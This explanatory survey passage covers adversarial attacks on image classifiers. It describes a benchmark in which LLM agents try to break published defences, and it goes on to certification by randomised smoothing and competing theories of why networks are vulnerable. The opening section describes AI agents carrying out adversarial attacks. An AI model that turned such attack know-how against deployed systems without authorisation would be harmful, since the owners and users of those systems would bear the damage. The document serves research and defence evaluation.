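If breaking defences mostly takes patient use of known techniques, an AI agent might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on defences from published research. The team filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, but couldn't get most of them to run within a few hours. The
 benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 cleaner versions of known defences from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures and has to return altered pictures within the budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its original value.

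The researchers' agent worked in four stages: getting the defence to classify a picture, making the whole program differentiable, trying a one-step attack, and extending that attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, or about 21%. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

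Some failures did concern the attack itself. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent wrapped it in code that supplied an invented one, the sum of the input pixels. The program ran without errors, but the gradient was useless. Adaptive attacks require fixing a defence's misleading gradients, and the agent never worked out how to do this.

In the final version of the benchmark, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the course versions. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broken 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real defences, so success on tidy exercises did not reliably predict success on research code.

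These scores are for models from mid-2025 and surely understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could read and test over 30 existing attack algorithms wrote new ones that outperformed all of them, although the targets were language models, not image classifiers. If agents can do the same against image defences, developers could use them to attack every new defence adaptively before publishing it, which few now have the expert time to do.

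An agent's failure to break a defence would still prove nothing about that defence. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack does not settle whether a defence works, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

### What a certificate proves

Attacks only set an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate, which proves that no change up to a given size alters the classifier's answer on a picture, sets a lower bound. Some certification methods compute how far a limited change to the input could move the classifier's scores. These calculations become loose or slow for large networks, and the most widely used alternative is randomised smoothing.

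Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the picture, often 1,000 or more, and reports the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability *p*, which is above one half. Then no change with an L2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. The attacker can't gain more than the part that doesn't overlap, however the network behaves inside it. No gradient enters the argument, so a misleading one can't spoil it.

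The program estimates *p* from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.25, the certified length is then 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, nearly three times the certified length. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate only covers changes of up to about 2.8/255.

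To reach 1.74 with the same noise, the classifier would have to give trillions of noisy copies the same label, without exception. More noise would extend the guarantee, but noise with σ = 1 would obscure a picture whose values only run from 0 to 1, and the classifier would make many more mistakes. This is why smoothing has mostly given useful guarantees for small L2 changes and has not replaced adversarial training at 8/255.

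A certificate for small L2 changes also doesn't cover a rotated sign or a recoloured bus. It relies on correct software, and Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if a permitted change can make a picture of a horse no longer look like a horse to people, a classifier with a valid certificate will still answer "horse".

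## Why the weak points exist

Adversarial training makes the errors around ordinary pictures rarer, but researchers still disagree about why those errors exist. A good explanation has to account for why small changes in a chosen direction can fool a network when much larger random changes don't, and why a change designed for one network often fools others.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the weak points to near-linear behaviour, which lets thousands of negligible changes add up, as in the linear model of cats and dogs. Simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, so extreme non-linearity, which earlier accounts had assumed was the cause, can't be a requirement. The best evidence that the idea applies to neural networks is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as if it were linear.

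Many image networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and apply a different linear formula in each one. If the linear explanation were exactly right, a picture and its attacked version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, with more changes of formula along the attack's direction than along a random one, and concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. This finding doesn't rule out a weaker version, because neighbouring regions can have similar formulas, and a score can then fall fairly steadily across many of them.

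Even the weaker version is incomplete. Salvatore and colleagues point out that it does not easily explain why projected gradient descent (PGD) works so much better than a single step. It also doesn't explain why adversarial training helps, since a hardened network can have the same number of inputs and the same components as an ordinary one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the angle of the decision boundary matters more. Photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary that leans towards the photographs along a direction in which they hardly vary can still classify them all correctly, but a short step in that direction crosses it.

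### Errors that are never far away

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task that they could analyse exactly. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres of different sizes a point lies on, in a high-dimensional space.

On such a sphere, almost every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If a classifier errs on 0.1% of that sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error can't exceed about 0.056, however the errors are arranged. Reducing the error rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, raises this limit only to about 0.086. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for every classifier on this task, so even a small test error rate guarantees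 nearby errors. The networks they trained came close to the bound.

The bound doesn't imply that a classifier must make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the same two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest number of points. Two random points on a sphere of radius *r* are nearly always about 1.41*r* apart, so the method can use the distances between points to tell which sphere they are on. Ordinary networks rarely find this solution in high dimensions.

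Photographs are also not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. On real pictures, test error is a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error. Hardened networks misclassify more unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do, yet their nearest errors are further away.

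Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dimension directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the pictures in three collections (photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures) to each of four widths, 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They then trained 192 networks, each on one resolution, and measured how much an attack had to change the pictures to succeed on 90% of them.

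Larger pictures needed smaller changes per pixel. For a hardened ResNet-50 on the food photographs, the typical change to a colour value fell from about 4.5 levels out of 255 at 64 pixels to 1.9 at 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, the average squared change fell about sixfold on food, 15-fold on seeds and more than 20-fold on the AI-generated pictures.

The geometric theories predict an effect in this direction, but it is weaker than their simplest version implies. In that version, the total length of the change stays the same as pictures grow. A picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, so the squared change per value should fall 39-fold. It fell by less in all three collections, so the total length increased. The linear explanation also predicts that more inputs help the attacker, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation.

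The geometric theorems also assume that the pictures in a category are fairly spread out, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that they are not. They fitted a box around each category. For the seeds, the average side (a geometric mean) shrank from about 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Some of this shrinkage may be artificial, because they had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed and made 100 altered copies of each photograph, which gave them barely more pictures than dimensions at the largest size. But the boxes were already small enough that one leading theorem gave a negative lower bound on the probability that an attack succeeds, so it guaranteed nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the pictures or from the networks.

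*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the fact that photographs occupy only a thin part of image space. Many directions lead out of that part, and a network that classifies photographs well can still misclassify points just outside it. This fits the static-like look of most attacks, but it can't be the full explanation, because searches through the output of image generators also find plausible pictures that networks misclassify.

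### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many attacks exploit patterns that really do help to identify objects. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture. For two categories with labels *y* of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if

the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero,

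and it is robust if

the average of [min over permitted changes δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] is still above zero.

A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can make it misleading. An example would be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. Ordinary training rewards a network for using this texture, just as it does for using ears. An attacker can then add the texture to a picture of a cat without anyone noticing.

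To test whether attacks contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment that seems certain to fail:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target label for every training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that always pairs the same two categories, such as "cat" with "dog".
3. Alter each picture slightly so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Save the altered picture under the target label. To a person, it looks like a picture of a cat that someone has labelled "dog".
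5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new network's accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer categories, the figures were 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with the fixed rule and 96.6% for normal training.

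The fixed rule is the harder test. Training pictures that look like cats are all labeled "dog", for example, so a network that relied on visible features would get nearly every test picture wrong. It could score 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations, and what it learned must also occur in unaltered pictures of dogs. With random targets, a few visible features could contribute to the accuracy. Gabriel Goh measured this contribution in a published response and found that it was small.

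Preetum Nakkiran showed in another response that not all attacks work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues accept the point. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments. Training on ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed rule. Training on attacks that fool one network but don't change the answers of similar networks gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. They call these attacks adversarial bugs, because they exploit quirks of one set of weights and contain nothing useful about dogs.

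Bugs are fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, 95% of ordinary attacks still produced the target label, compared with 4% of bugs. About 86% of the bugs went back to the original label.

To find out how common bugs are, they compared the answers of four other networks before and after each successful attack. These networks differed from the target only in their random starting weights. An attack counted as hardly affecting them if it moved their answers less than a tenth as far as the typical gap between the two categories. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of attacks hardly affected the other networks. At the standard budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did, so attacks of that size almost always use shared patterns. A weakness of this measure is that it assumes an attack that transfers must use patterns in the data, which is part of what Ilyas and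 colleagues set out to show.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a hardened network uses, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' version, such a network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on normal pictures. At 8/255, it had only 2.0%, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. Most attacks on it used shared patterns instead of bugs, so the network had apparently built non-robust features again from the filtered pictures. The weak points therefore depend on both what the data contain and how a network processes them.

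### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a possible account of what happens inside the network. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often think of a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the layer can store many more than 512 features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference.

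Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features whose interference adds up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the network's reading of "dog", but together they add 1, as much as the "dog" feature at full strength.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were in the training data, because a network stores more features when they seldom occur together. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing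 the data could have affected vulnerability in other ways, but Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, have made the networks harder to attack. They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features a network stored. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

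Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can yet count all the features in a ResNet-18, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's output from a small number of active features. It did this more accurately for hardened networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last part of the network, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as unaltered pictures did. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some of them might make its output easier to rebuild even if the overlaps between features stayed the same. As Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, the experiment also can't show that superposition causes vulnerability, because it varied robustness and measured superposition. Testing the cause would require changing the superposition in a real network and measuring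 whether its robustness changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025, came closer to doing this. They began with an artificial task in which the input lists evidence for several categories, and the right answer is the category with the largest total. A program can recalculate the totals after every change, which removes the usual doubt about whether an attack has changed the true label. The network has to pass the evidence for *k* categories through *m* numbers. When *m* was smaller than *k*, the categories overlapped and attacks succeeded. When *m* equalled *k*, the network kept the categories at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks worked. With *m* fixed at 2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two categories to 11.1% for eight.

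For this network, the best way to raise the score of category *b* over category *a* is to change the input in the direction

*W*ᵀ(*w*_b − *w*_a),

where *W* is the matrix that compresses the input, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and *w*_a and *w*_b are the directions along which the network reads the two categories. PGD's attacks matched this direction closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. That is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is simply the gradient of a linear network, and PGD follows the gradient whether or not the categories overlap. The absence of successful attacks at *m* = *k* is much better evidence. Together with the steady fall in robustness as the overlap grew, it shows that superposition can cause adversarial examples.

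Stevinson and colleagues then put a similar bottleneck just before the final layer of vision transformers. When it squeezed CIFAR-10's ten categories into two numbers, the overlaps between categories predicted which other scores an attack would raise or lower, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation dropped to 0.16. The overlaps therefore shape the attacks, but removing them did not make the networks robust. At an attack budget of 2/255, the transformers classified 11.5% of attacked pictures correctly with the narrowest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest. The networks with the narrow bottleneck also misclassified many more unaltered pictures. Of the pictures that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly afterward with the narrow bottleneck and 15% with the wide one.

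Stevinson and colleagues take these results as a sign that the vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. The results are also evidence that superposition in the final layer isn't the main cause, but superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't widen, still could be.

### Pictures that fill almost all of image space

Salvatore and colleagues look at everything a network would accept as a cat, instead of at the neighbourhood of one photograph. For each category, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible pictures to which it gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sample the set as follows:

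1. Start from a picture of pure random noise.
2. Change it along the gradient that raises the network's confidence in, say, "cat".
3. Cut any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to that range.
4. Repeat until the confidence passes 90%, then save the picture and start again from new noise.

For an ordinary network, the results still look like noise, much like the fooling images that SPOOF and its predecessors produced. To measure how many dimensions the samples spread over, Salvatore and colleagues use the participation ratio,

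(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 10.

On CIFAR-10, a standard network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. Another method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio for a ResNet-50 was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The figures for CLIP were similar, and its ratio was as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

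Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's "cat" region fills so much of image space that every picture is close to it. If so, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and they found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, and the search had to travel further from the starting noise to reach their regions. In the best networks, a few samples from the categories with the lowest ratios looked like horses, dogs or deer.

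The correlation is clear, but the two measurements are not independent. Pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change to noise is enough to make a network confidently classify it as "cat", the resulting samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio must be close to 3,072. A high ratio may therefore be another sign that small changes easily alter the network's answer, which is also what low robust accuracy measures.

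The 90% confidence threshold adds to the problem because hardened networks are usually much less confident than that on real test pictures. The search has to push them well above their normal confidence, while many ordinary networks reach 90% anyway. Some of the difference between networks could therefore come from confidence instead of robustness.

The comparison with people has a similar flaw. The figure of 10 to 20 describes the photographs in a collection, which are only some of the pictures that people would call a cat. People also recognise drawings, and photographs with a little noise added to every pixel, so the full set of pictures they would call a cat extends at least a short way in all 3,072 dimensions. The network's region is surely far larger than the human one, but these numbers don't measure how much larger.

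Salvatore and colleagues also support the causal step with a simplified model, in which each region is an ellipsoid at a random place in image space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to 50. The region is still beyond an attacker's reach, because a budget of 8/255 allows a change with a squared length of at most about 3.

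Two details of the data also suggest that dimension and robustness are less closely connected than the explanation requires. One hardened network had a robust accuracy of 43% even though the ratios for its categories ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can become much more robust while some regions still fill nearly the whole space. The comparison also omits networks that hide their gradients, because they are hard to sample. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to shrink these regions. If training a network to shrink them, without using attacks, raised its robust accuracy, the case for dimension as a cause would be much stronger.

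### Transfer, and how the explanations fit together

The explanations differ most in how well they account for attacks transferring between classifiers. Geometry alone doesn't explain it. The sphere bound implies that every imperfect classifier has errors nearby, but two classifiers could have theirs in different places. Regions that fill image space don't explain transfer either, because a step into one network's "dog" region may not enter another's. On the linear account, an attack transfers if two networks have learned similar weights, but the account doesn't explain why they would.

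Ilyas and colleagues suggest that attacks on one network also fool others because networks trained on similar photographs learn the same invisible patterns. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled pictures they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's attacks. Five designs are a small sample, but the finding that bugs do not transfer and new networks learn nothing from them also supports the explanation.

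Superposition adds a mechanism for why attacks transfer between networks. In the artificial task, the data determined how each network arranged its features, and that arrangement determined which attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and controlled which features tended to occur together. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features followed one overall pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

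These accounts are mostly compatible. The linear account describes how small contributions add up, and superposition suggests which contributions a network is sensitive to. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition would also explain the mislabelled-picture experiment, if attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right. Bugs probably need a separate explanation. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs lie where the loss changes sharply. They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still work after small disturbances, makes bugs rarer. At 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 64% to 28% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, where nearly all attacks use shared patterns, robust accuracy stayed below 1%.

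A network with room to store every feature separately would still learn the invisible patterns in photographs, so it would still be easy to attack if those patterns are the main cause of the weak points. If superposition is the main cause, the network should be robust without adversarial training. The artificial task can't be used to test which explanation is right, because it contains no invisible patterns and all of its evidence counts towards the true label. The vision transformers with a wide final layer stayed vulnerable, which slightly favours the invisible-pattern explanation. A proper test would have to remove the overlaps from every layer of a network trained on photographs, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.
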